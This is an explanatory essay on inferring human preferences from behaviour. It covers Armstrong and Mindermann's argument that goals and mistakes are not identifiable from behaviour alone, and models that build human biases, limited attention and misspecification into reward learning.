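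These pairs are short because each can be built by adding a little to the shortest program that describes a compatible pair. One brief instruction, "run this planner on this reward function", produces the policy. Another, such as "ignore the rewards and do this", turns the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. If the shortest program has 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions together take 200, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits.

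Reversing a sensible pair is just as cheap. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If we put a minus sign in front of both a person's goals and their way of pursuing them, the two signs cancel and the reversed pair produces exactly the same behaviour. The reversed pair also takes only slightly longer to describe. If the original pair describes a patient who takes painkillers to relieve pain, the reversed one describes a patient who wants pain and is always wrong about how to get it.

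These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which such instructions are short. Without this assumption, one could invent a language that describes the sensible pair with a single 0 and needs very long programs for every other pair. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages can express "ignore the input" and "reverse the sign" very briefly.

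Other ways of measuring simplicity don't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't count against the habit pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours habit, and penalising only complicated planners favours obedience. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex might still allow a pair that used habit in half of all situations and obedience in the rest. In an introduction to Armstrong's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models, but still takes it as a sign that those methods would fail too.

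### The part that remains a conjecture

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. It leaves open whether a sensible pair, one that fits people's judgements about what is rational, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, for three reasons.

A sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about people's errors. For anchoring, for example, it must imply how much an irrelevant number distorts a particular person's offers for chocolate and for wine, not just that anchoring exists. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because under habit and obedience nobody makes mistakes, and under reversed obedience everybody makes the largest possible mistake at every step.

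The second reason is that people disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, and the same person's judgement can change with the order in which questions are asked. Any division of behaviour into goals and errors would therefore reflect the person who made it as well as the person who acted. The third reason is that people have searched for a very long time for a simple recipe for making this division and have not found one.

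A referee of an earlier draft called a formal version of this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the later explanation convincing. The three reasons make the conjecture plausible, but they mostly show that a sensible pair is complex. The conjecture depends on whether the pair is more complex than the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour.

### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, based a reply on this gap. He argued that the sensible pair might be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour. The habit pair has to contain the whole policy, and the shortest way to write down that policy may be to describe the person's real goals and ways of thinking and then run them. In that case, the habit pair is the sensible pair plus extra instructions, and Occam's razor gives us reason to reject it.

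Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. But the choice of programming language can easily shift the difference in length by 20 bits. When two hypotheses differ only in two minus signs, which one gets the higher prior probability may depend more on the language than on the person.

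Kokotajlo also argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning proves too much, because it would also imply that Occam's razor is useless in physics, which few people would accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. One degenerate explanation has empty initial conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Another puts the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest explanation. The real laws are also complex, and physicists have not finished finding them.

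Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict what happens, and the equivalent task here is to predict what a person will do. Occam's razor may be fine for that, but even an observer with unlimited data and intelligence would still have to take the further step of dividing the person's policy into goals and errors. Kokotajlo replied that physicists take a similar step, since they need to separate laws from initial conditions to work out what would have happened if things had started differently.

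Physicists, however, can see the same laws at work under many starting conditions, by dropping balls from various heights. An observer of Ines sees her planner work with only one reward function, her own. To test a theory of her planner in the same way, the observer would have to change what she wants without changing how she pursues it. Giving her salty food makes her want water, but it works as a test only if thirst changes her goals and not her planner, which is the kind of thing the observer is trying to find out.

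Armstrong's other answer is that a sensible pair contains enough information to calculate both what a person does and how large their mistakes are. The pair must therefore be longer than a description of the behaviour alone, unless there is a simple way to work out the mistakes from the behaviour. Armstrong takes the fact that nobody has found such a way as evidence that there isn't one. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, however, searching for the shortest program that reproduces everything the person would do is such a way. Armstrong's evidence is weak because nobody could carry out that search, so nobody has tried it.

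Shah expects physics to follow simple laws that hold whatever the starting conditions, but he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove everything they did. If people have no such function, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have many interacting parts, none of which is the reward. Kokotajlo thought this likely too, and concluded that people would have to debate which parts an AI system should serve and which it should improve on.

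Kokotajlo's reply shows that Armstrong and Mindermann have not proved that Occam's razor favours degenerate answers, but it doesn't show that the razor leads to the right ones. Simplicity can still help once we have agreed roughly how people pursue their goals. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, conspicuously and to ineffective charities. This person might want to help and be making several separate mistakes, or might want to be seen as caring. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason. But we reach it only because we have already ruled out the possibility that the person wants the poor to suffer and is very bad at making that happen.

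### Assumptions that could fill the gap

Separating goals from mistakes requires an assumption about what counts as each, and behaviour alone cannot establish that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption. One example is that people usually take what they prefer, and the noisily rational formula is a much more specific one.

A weaker assumption is that people learn. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* imagines a small child who sees a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, the child reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. We can learn little from one choice, but the change suggests that the child prefers cupcakes.

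*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer under such an assumption. It studies a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero with experience. In general, an observer can find out which action this learner likes best in each situation, but not how it ranks the others. Under stronger assumptions, such as noisily rational choice, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each situation. Even the weak assumption is normative, though, because it treats whatever people settle into doing as what they want. That seems right when the habit is eating cupcakes, but doubtful when it is smoking.

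Observers could also use brain data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and expect him to win because he seems confident. Her call fits both explanations, but if we could read the program in her brain that produced it, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low.

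This works only if a variable called "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and neurons have no such labels. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two common ways of deciding what an internal state represents. One is to look at what causes the state, so neurons that fire when a cat appears may represent cats. The other is to look at what the state causes, such as a search for cats. Philosophers have no complete theory of this kind, and theories that rely only on what a state causes leave many cases undecided.

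In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggests looking for preferences in people's mental models, in which they imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises the next stage of his plan, which is to sort these partial preferences by level, with preferences about preferences at the top, and combine them into a utility function.

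A critic in the discussion of the Alice post calls this the most promising approach to value learning but sees several gaps. When I imagine what you want, my brain contains a labelled model of you, and the labels describe your wants rather than mine. Researchers would need a rule for telling the two kinds of label apart, and another for deciding whether reflexes express values. Brain data therefore reduces the number of assumptions we need but doesn't eliminate them. It helps most if goals exist as separate parts of the brain. The machine with the buttons had no such separate part, so we could read its whole program and still found no goal there.

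Asking people what they want is not enough to separate their goals from their mistakes, because speaking is also behaviour, and a planner can explain it like any other action. Ines could be perfectly rational, hate tea and still say "I love tea", provided that saying so serves some purpose of hers.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, developers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the system can then make sense of everything people have written about their goals and errors. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that a few labels are not enough. The system can predict the contents of a psychology paper but cannot use them as evidence about which of our habits are mistakes. Some biases, like anchoring, are more similar to matters of taste than to other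 biases, such as hindsight bias.

Large language models learn from this same writing, and they now give sensible-sounding judgements about ordinary goals and mistakes. This favours the optimistic scenario for familiar cases. It shows that a system can learn to separate goals from mistakes as people do, but not that people separate them correctly or that the system would do equally well in unfamiliar cases.

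A reader of Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People often discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. The difference could reveal a bias in one or the other, but it would not show which one is biased. Someone who eats cake while approving of salad may be weak-willed, or may approve of salad only because it sounds respectable.

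People regularly infer one another's goals and often agree. Most of us can recognise anger, for example, and think that being drunk impairs judgement. Armstrong therefore calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He proposes extracting the assumptions people already use about each other and giving them to the machine.

The critic objects that the assumptions people use to interpret each other are as hard to determine from behaviour as their preferences are. To learn from Franz's judgment that Ines made a mistake, a system needs to know whether Franz was trying to judge her accurately and how good he is at it. That requires a theory of Franz's own goals and errors, which raises the same problem. Armstrong concedes that extracting these assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but he doesn't think either is impossible.

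The objection succeeds against any claim that observation alone can separate goals from mistakes, but developers can stop the regress. A system can learn to predict which actions people will call mistakes without knowing what goes on in their heads, just as it can predict which drink they will take. Its developers then have to decide to count such verdicts as correct, perhaps those of informed people who have had time to think. This decision is itself a normative assumption, but people can at least state it openly and argue about it.

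### Assuming that people are rational

Philosophers met this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1973, Donald Davidson described what he called radical interpretation, the task of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. According to Chalmers, Davidson's interpreter may use only the person's behaviour. In his 1974 reply, David Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man named Karl, including those about his brain.

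Both held that an interpreter has to assume the person is largely rational, which is called the principle of charity. If we let Karl have any beliefs and pursue his desires in any way, we could interpret his behaviour however we liked. In the terms used here, charity is a normative assumption about planners. It rules out the interpretations in which Ines hates tea but always takes it and the patient longs for pain.

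Unlimited charity goes wrong in the other direction, because the most rational person imaginable is the one in the obedience pair, who wants to do exactly what they do and never fails. An interpreter with unlimited charity would conclude that a student whose offers follow an irrelevant number likes paying prices close to that number. They would also conclude that X changes what the machine with the buttons enjoys, and by the same reasoning that coercive brain surgery never frustrates anybody's wishes. An interpreter therefore has to limit the goals people can have as well as the mistakes they can make. Lewis's version of charity does this by requiring beliefs and desires that make sense given Karl's life history. This excludes the obedience pair, but only because the interpreter already has views about which desires make sense.

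The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the assumption of rationality a more practical role, as a way to predict behaviour. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a chess computer, whose next move we can often guess by assuming it wants to win.

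In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong points out that Dennett's aim is prediction, whereas an assistant needs to know which preferences to satisfy. Predicting people's behaviour correctly does not guarantee identifying their preferences, because a pair and its reverse give identical predictions. Armstrong thinks we confuse the two tasks because evolution gave us one mechanism for both. We understand other people partly by imagining ourselves in their place, so we predict what they will do and infer what they want at the same time. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of thunder for the same reason, although an observer without human instincts would find electromagnetism far simpler.

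Imagining ourselves in someone's place has an advantage over charity because it lets us expect other people to make the mistakes we make, but it works less well for people unlike us. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If each group relied on its own instincts, the two could assign different goals to the same person, and that person's behaviour might not show either group that it was wrong.

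Armstrong also concludes that having a certain preference is an interpretation we choose, not a fact about the world. A commenter on that post disagrees, saying that they prefer a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. They compare preferences to temperature, where some things really are hotter than others whatever scale we choose, even one that gives hotter things lower numbers.

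The mathematics shows that behaviour and simplicity together may fail to single out a person's goals. This is compatible with there being a fact about what those goals are, so it does not support Armstrong's conclusion. Someone in severe pain knows that they want the pain to stop without having to study their own behaviour. Other people can know this too, but only if they trust what the person tells them or assume that the person's pain is like their own.

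## Building human error into the model

Ines walks home past a doughnut shop. On 8 of 10 walks she buys a doughnut, and later in the evening she regrets it. An observer who applies the noisily rational formula ignores the regret. She buys at odds of 4 to 1, so β × gap must be ln 4, where the gap is how much more she values buying than walking past. At β = 1, the observer puts the gap at about 1.39. If she keeps buying at the same rate, watching her for longer makes the observer more confident in this mistaken estimate, which stays at 1.39 while its standard error falls from about 0.8 after 10 walks to 0.08 after 1,000.

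The formula allows only for errors that make choices more random. It cannot represent an error that leads someone to take the worse option most of the time, so it implies that whatever Ines does more often is better. AI researchers have tried four repairs: writing known biases into the model, learning the biases from data, deriving errors from people's limited time and attention, and letting β differ between judgements. Researchers cannot tell goals from mistakes using behaviour alone, so each repair also needs a normative assumption.

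### Writing in known biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built simulated agents with two flaws. The agents could have false beliefs, for example about which shops were open, and they discounted the future hyperbolically, which is a form of present bias. They chose by the noisily rational formula, but with distorted values:

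P(a) is proportional to exp(β × EU(a)), where

EU(a) = u(a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of what follows.

Here d is the delay before the agent gets the utility, and a larger k means more impatience. A naive agent expects to stick to its plans, while a sophisticated one foresees that it will give in to temptation. The observer starts with a prior over the agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience, β and type, and updates all of them together from the agent's actions.

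In one test, an agent walked around a small grid with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut chain. Over three trips it ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by a long route that avoided passing a doughnut shop. Under a model without present bias, the agent prefers doughnuts and the café trip is noise. The model of Evans and colleagues, which includes present bias, gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. The detour is evidence for that preference, since someone who simply likes doughnuts has no reason to walk further to avoid them.

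Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the agent preferred the café. That is close to the model's figure, but also within the margin of error of an even split. The similarity shows that the model agrees with onlookers, who could be wrong about the agent in the same way.

To apply the idea to Ines, suppose a doughnut gives her pleasure g at once and costs her c later, through a spoiled dinner and a bad night. With the present-bias weight φ, she acts on g − φc, and her walks show that this equals 1.39. If she gave both effects full weight, the doughnut would be worth

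g − c = 1.39 − (1 − φ)c.

With φ = 0.7, this is positive if c is below 4.6 and negative if c is above. So even an observer who knows φ exactly can't tell from her walks whether the doughnuts are worth the later harm.

The observer could work out c by comparing how often Ines orders the doughnut on the spot with how often she orders it in advance. If c is 6, then g is 5.59. When Ines orders on Monday for Friday, both effects lie in the future, so she values the doughnut at 0.7 × (5.59 − 6) = −0.29 and orders it 43% of the time instead of 80%. The observer still has to decide to treat the full-weight ranking as her preferences, as Evans and colleagues did when they identified an agent's preferences with its undiscounted utilities.

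Building the wrong bias into a model can also mislead an observer. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer whose model included only present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that any list of biases depends on what psychologists have discovered so far.

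### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person's choices can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational person's, provided the observer knows the bias. They used simulated people because no one can check an inference against a real person's reward function. They altered the standard calculation of the best plan in eight ways, to produce biases such as noise, short-sightedness and optimism, and gave the observer the correct model each time. In small random environments, seven of the eight biases allowed better inferences than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. The exception was a bias that exaggerated losses relative to gains.

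Their driving simulation shows why. A car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer trying to infer the reward function typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. That difference in behaviour raised the typical probability to 50%.

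Random errors can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A perfect chooser takes the better of two options every time, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer who knows β can work out the size of the gap from how often the person chooses each option. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a similar advantage when the facts are uncertain. For example, a doctor's decisions in borderline cases reveal much more about how they weigh a missed infection against a needless prescription than their decisions to treat obvious infections.

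The benefit disappears if the observer gets the bias wrong. When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as noisily rational, the observer could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. An observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one using the noisily rational model. This is encouraging for the first repair, although each simulated person had only one bias and real people have several at once.

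### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to infer a person's rewards without choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the trained network behave as the person did. Because many combinations of planner and reward fit any behaviour, they had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the person's goals in some of those tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

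They tested both versions on 12 simulated people moving around grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Six had no random noise in their choices, and the other six had the same habits with noise added. The table gives the average reward from acting on the inferred goals, as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Model of the person | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choice | 87% | 47% |
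| Network that assumes noisily rational choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from near-perfect choice and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning calculation, no learning | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. This was true for people whose choices had no noise, for whom the exact calculation did best, but for noisy people, learning the biases did far better than an exact calculation that ignored those biases. Both results depended on the added assumptions. When the network learned the planner and rewards together without first assuming near-perfect choice, pursuing the inferred goals earned less than 3% of the possible reward.

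To use this method on Ines, an observer could first watch her in tasks where her goal is clear, such as a game scored in points. But the observer would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistake in the game as outside the doughnut shop. Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns from data how flawed behaviour relates to rewards, so it too needs examples where someone already knows the rewards.

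Another weakness of the noisily rational model is that it treats each error as a fresh accident. Suppose a commuter's only aim is to get to work quickly and they take a slow route four days in a row. The model still predicts the fast route on day five, because past errors have no effect on its predictions. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, applied the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

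P(π) is proportional to exp(β × J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that a person can expect from following policy π. Better policies are more likely, but a person who has a poor one will keep following it. After four slow trips, the model predicts a fifth.

They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the noisily rational model predicted players' moves no better than guessing. With less than three minutes of data from a player, the new model did almost as well as one trained on many recordings of other players.

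The goal in the game was known, and Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring unknown goals to later work. But their formula implies that even an observer who knew Ines's policy exactly would remain uncertain about her reward function, because people with different reward functions can end up with the same habit. Watching her take a thousand walks would therefore not make the observer nearly certain that she wants doughnuts, nor would it show that her habit is bad.

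### Errors from limited time and attention

Some errors may have a common source, which is that thinking takes time and effort. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people often satisfice, looking through their options only until they find one that is good enough. If Ines satisfices and the doughnut shop is the first shop she passes, her purchases show that a doughnut is good enough as a snack, but not that she likes it better than the fruit on sale at the next corner, because she stopped looking before she got there.

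Resource-rational models try to derive such shortcuts. They assume that a person uses the way of deciding, h, that gives the highest value of

expected value of the option that h selects − cost of using h,

where the cost covers time, effort and attention. Suppose a doughnut agrees with Ines on 60% of evenings, when it is worth 2, and disagrees with her on the other 40%, when it is worth −2. If she buys one every evening out of habit, she gets 0.4 on average. If she stops to think about how she feels and buys only when a doughnut will agree with her, she gets 1.2 minus the cost of thinking, so thinking pays when it costs less than 0.8.

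Now suppose that she is in a hurry on half her walks and that stopping to think then lowers her utility by 1. Over ten walks, she buys a doughnut on all five hurried ones and, if thinking takes little effort on the other five, on three of those. She regrets two of the eight doughnuts. An observer who notes when she is in a hurry would know to give her unhurried choices more weight. The model also predicts that she will make fewer errors if the stakes double. Thinking is then worthwhile whenever it lowers her utility by less than 1.6, so she should stop to think even when she is in a hurry.

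It is harder to explain regret over nearly every doughnut as a result of limited resources for thinking. A habit of walking past takes no more thought than a habit of buying, and it would serve the person better. One could assume that changing habits takes effort, but an observer who can add such assumptions freely can make almost any behaviour look like the best use of limited resources. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour resource rationality partly because it limits the errors an observer has to consider, but it does so only if there is independent evidence of how much effort thinking takes.

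Limited attention has a similar effect on teaching. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop and forget about the person standing nearby. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, represent this by giving each feature of the task its own rationality parameter:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−S)),

S = sum over features i of βᵢ × wᵢ × [fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B)].

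Here fᵢ(A) measures feature i in option A, such as the distance between the mug and the bystander, and wᵢ is how much the teacher cares about it. A βᵢ of 0 means the teacher ignored the feature. Only the product βᵢ × wᵢ affects the choice, so ignoring a feature looks the same as not caring about it. To tell them apart, Merker and colleagues use statistical patterns in the demonstrations to find features the teacher neglected, and ask a language model which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot then asks the teacher to compare options that differ in the neglected features.

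In simulations, the rewards inferred after five such questions scored 13% better than those inferred with the standard method. In a study of 12 people, the targeted questions improved the results, and so did telling participants which feature to focus on. The researchers could check the answers because they had told participants what the robot should aim for. But focusing on one feature taught the robot nothing about how that feature should trade off against the others, and in simulations with a single neglected feature, performance rose at first and then declined.

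*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) calls the target of this kind of inference "deliberative reward", which is roughly how a person would evaluate the options after considering everything relevant. This is a reasonable target for a robot carrying coffee, whose teacher would readily agree that they forgot the bystander. But it depends on what counts as relevant, which a language model partly determines in Merker and colleagues' method.

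### A different β for each judgement

If some of a person's judgements are more reliable than others, an observer can give each its own β. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaced the constant with a function of the situation. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and let β depend on the answer a person chose. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that this choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

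β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a judgement with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05.

β depends on the choice as well as the situation, and this can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the language model rates doughnut shops as tempting and assigns β = 0.05 to all ten of Ines's walks. Her 80% share still implies that β × gap = 1.39, so the gap is now about 28, and the observer infers that she likes doughnuts twenty times as much as before. If the language model instead assigns β = 0.05 only to the eight purchases and β = 0.95 to the other two walks, the best-fitting value of a doughnut is about 2.2 less than that of walking past. In general, the option whose supporting choices have the larger total β has the higher inferred value. With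 these settings, it would take about twenty purchases to outweigh one walk on which she resisted.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions designed to trigger biases. One has 205 multiple-choice questions covering 8 biases. The other, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, after the researchers left out stereotyping. A typical question describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people pick the second answer, which cannot be more likely than the first.

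The researchers simulated all the annotators by labelling the biased answer as preferred more often than the correct one, by default three times as often. They fitted a reward function to these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer on CogBias. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed β = 1 | β set for each judgement |
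|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, training on mostly biased labels almost eliminated correct answers. With a varying β, the model did better than before training, even when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one. On the smaller collection, with three biased labels for every correct one, the model was right 49.2% of the time with a varying β and about 9–10% with a fixed one. That test had only 21 questions, and the gain of 8.3 percentage points over the untrained model could be due to chance.

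The improvement came from the judging model. Compared with a fixed β, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. The method replaces the annotators' majority view with the judge's, so it works as well as the judge does.

In these experiments, the people who wrote the answer keys largely decided what counted as a bias. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the CogBias judge tended to get the answer backwards, and reversed its scores for those. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

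That is a good answer for the Linda problem, because probability theory settles the question whatever anyone prefers. It is weaker for patterns such as giving losses extra weight, since economists disagree about whether those are errors or tastes. Nothing comparable to probability theory settles whether buying doughnuts is an error. A judge that flags Ines's purchases is relying on a view about how she should eat, and the low β makes that view look like a measure of noise. Her own regret would be a better reason to lower β than a language model's assessment of her purchases.

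### People who are still learning what they like

A person may also choose badly because they have not yet learned what they enjoy. Someone new to a film service might try comedies and documentaries before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from all these choices when the early ones are mostly experiments.

Its weaker assumption is that the viewer is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average regret per evening shrinks towards zero. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 to them, their regret after T evenings is the total value they would have got by always watching the best genre, minus the total they actually got.

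Under this assumption, a recommender can limit regret by suggesting whatever genre the viewer chose last time. If the viewer's total regret over T evenings is at most f(T), the regret from following the recommendations is at most 1 + f(T), because the recommender repeats the viewer's choices one evening late and can lose at most 1 on the first evening. For example, if the viewer loses 10 over 100 evenings while learning, the recommender loses at most 11. When the best choice depends on the situation, such as whether the viewer is alone or with children, the bound becomes f(T) plus the number of situations.

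No method can guarantee to recover the rest of the viewer's preferences. Suppose someone watches thrillers every night from the start. They have no regret whether they like all genres equally or like only thrillers. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate of their reward function must be far off in at least one of them, however much viewing data the recommender collects. If the service loses its thrillers, the recommender has no basis for choosing between comedies and documentaries.

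The observer can recover the rest if the viewer applies the noisily rational formula to estimates of each genre's value that converge on the true values. The observer then works backwards from how often the viewer has chosen each genre, and the average error shrinks over time. The observer must know β, and the viewer must have tried every genre at least once. Recovery is slow for genres the viewer rarely picks. Researchers don't yet know whether comparable guarantees hold for some other measures of error under this assumption.

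The guarantees also assume that the observer only watches, whereas a recommender affects what people try. If the film service always suggests last night's genre and the viewer goes along with it, the viewer may never discover thrillers. The viewer would then no longer behave like a no-regret learner, so the recommender would lose its guarantee by following the strategy that the guarantee supports. A recommender meant to learn what people like therefore has reason to keep offering them unfamiliar things, even though this serves them somewhat less well tonight.

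### How much a small mistake in the model matters

None of these repairs gives an exact model of a person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how far a nearly correct model can lead an observer astray. Let g be the way a person really turns a reward function into a policy, and f the observer's model of it. If the person's true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R that explains it, so that

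f(R) = g(R*).

The model f is ε-robust to g if every reward function R that the observer could infer in this way is within a distance ε of R*, and some technical conditions hold. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which differences between f and g keep the error below a given ε. Some differences are harmless. For example, if the observer uses the wrong β, the inferred rewards are all too large or too small by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But they conclude overall that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors.

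For example, if Ines buys a doughnut on 51% of walks, the noisily rational formula with β = 1 puts its value at 0.04 above walking past. If she buys on 49%, it is 0.04 below. A flaw in the model equivalent to a two-percentage-point change in how often she buys therefore turns the inferred reward function into its opposite, at a distance of 1. If β really is 1, the error is trivial because she hardly cares either way. But if her choices are very noisy and β is 0.01, the same percentages mean a difference of 4 in each direction, and the mistake matters.

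An error in a parameter can be just as damaging. In the present-bias model, the full value of the doughnut was 1.39 − (1 − φ)c. An observer who uses the wrong φ misjudges this value by the error in φ times c. If φ is 0.8 and the observer assumes 0.7, then with c = 6 the doughnut seems to be worth −0.41 when it is worth 0.19. The error grows without limit as the delayed cost c grows. Skalse and Abate also analyse mistakes of this type, including errors about how strongly a person discounts the future.

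More data does not correct such errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers tasks in which part of the situation is hidden, so the learner must rely on beliefs about it. In its simulations, additional comparisons reduced the random error in the inferred reward but did not remove the error that came from inaccurate beliefs.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Under certain assumptions, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models of people would reliably lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions is hard to interpret, and that another, which requires a single reward function to fit the data best, is usually false. They also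 reject measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing how any policies are ranked, while two sets of tiny rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

The theorems show that large errors are possible, but not how often they occur. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, roughly correct models of bias did much better than the noisily rational one, so improving the model seems worthwhile even though it will never be perfect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that how much error is acceptable depends on what the reward function is for. A machine that only has to imitate someone can use a wrong reward function as long as it produces the right behaviour. An assistant deciding whether to steer Ines past the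 doughnut shop needs the reward function itself to be right, and a good fit to her walks cannot confirm that. It would have to check its conclusion against other evidence, such as what she says when someone points out the pattern.

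## Whether people regard their inconsistencies as mistakes

An observer who isn't sure whether Ines's doughnuts are a mistake can show her the pattern and ask her. Researchers have done the same with people whose choices violate the axioms. If people see the conflict and want to remove it, their own wishes give an economist or an assistant a reason to make their choices more coherent. If they see it and are content with it, correcting their choices would hold them to a standard they reject.

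### Savage changes his mind

At a symposium in Paris in 1952, Allais put his questions to Leonard Savage, who chose A and D, a combination his own axioms rule out. Savage later laid the gambles out as numbered lottery tickets, much like the 100 balls above, and saw that his choice made no difference on 89 of them. On the other 11, he preferred a guaranteed fortune to a 10-in-11 chance of a larger one. He therefore kept A, switched from D to C, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a car buyer who orders a radio because it hardly changes the total price, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

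Savage was not a neutral subject. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried his argument on 29 other people. After choosing, each person read an argument against their choice, either a case for obeying the axiom or Allais's case for violating it, and then chose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common pattern. But the choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small to support firm conclusions.

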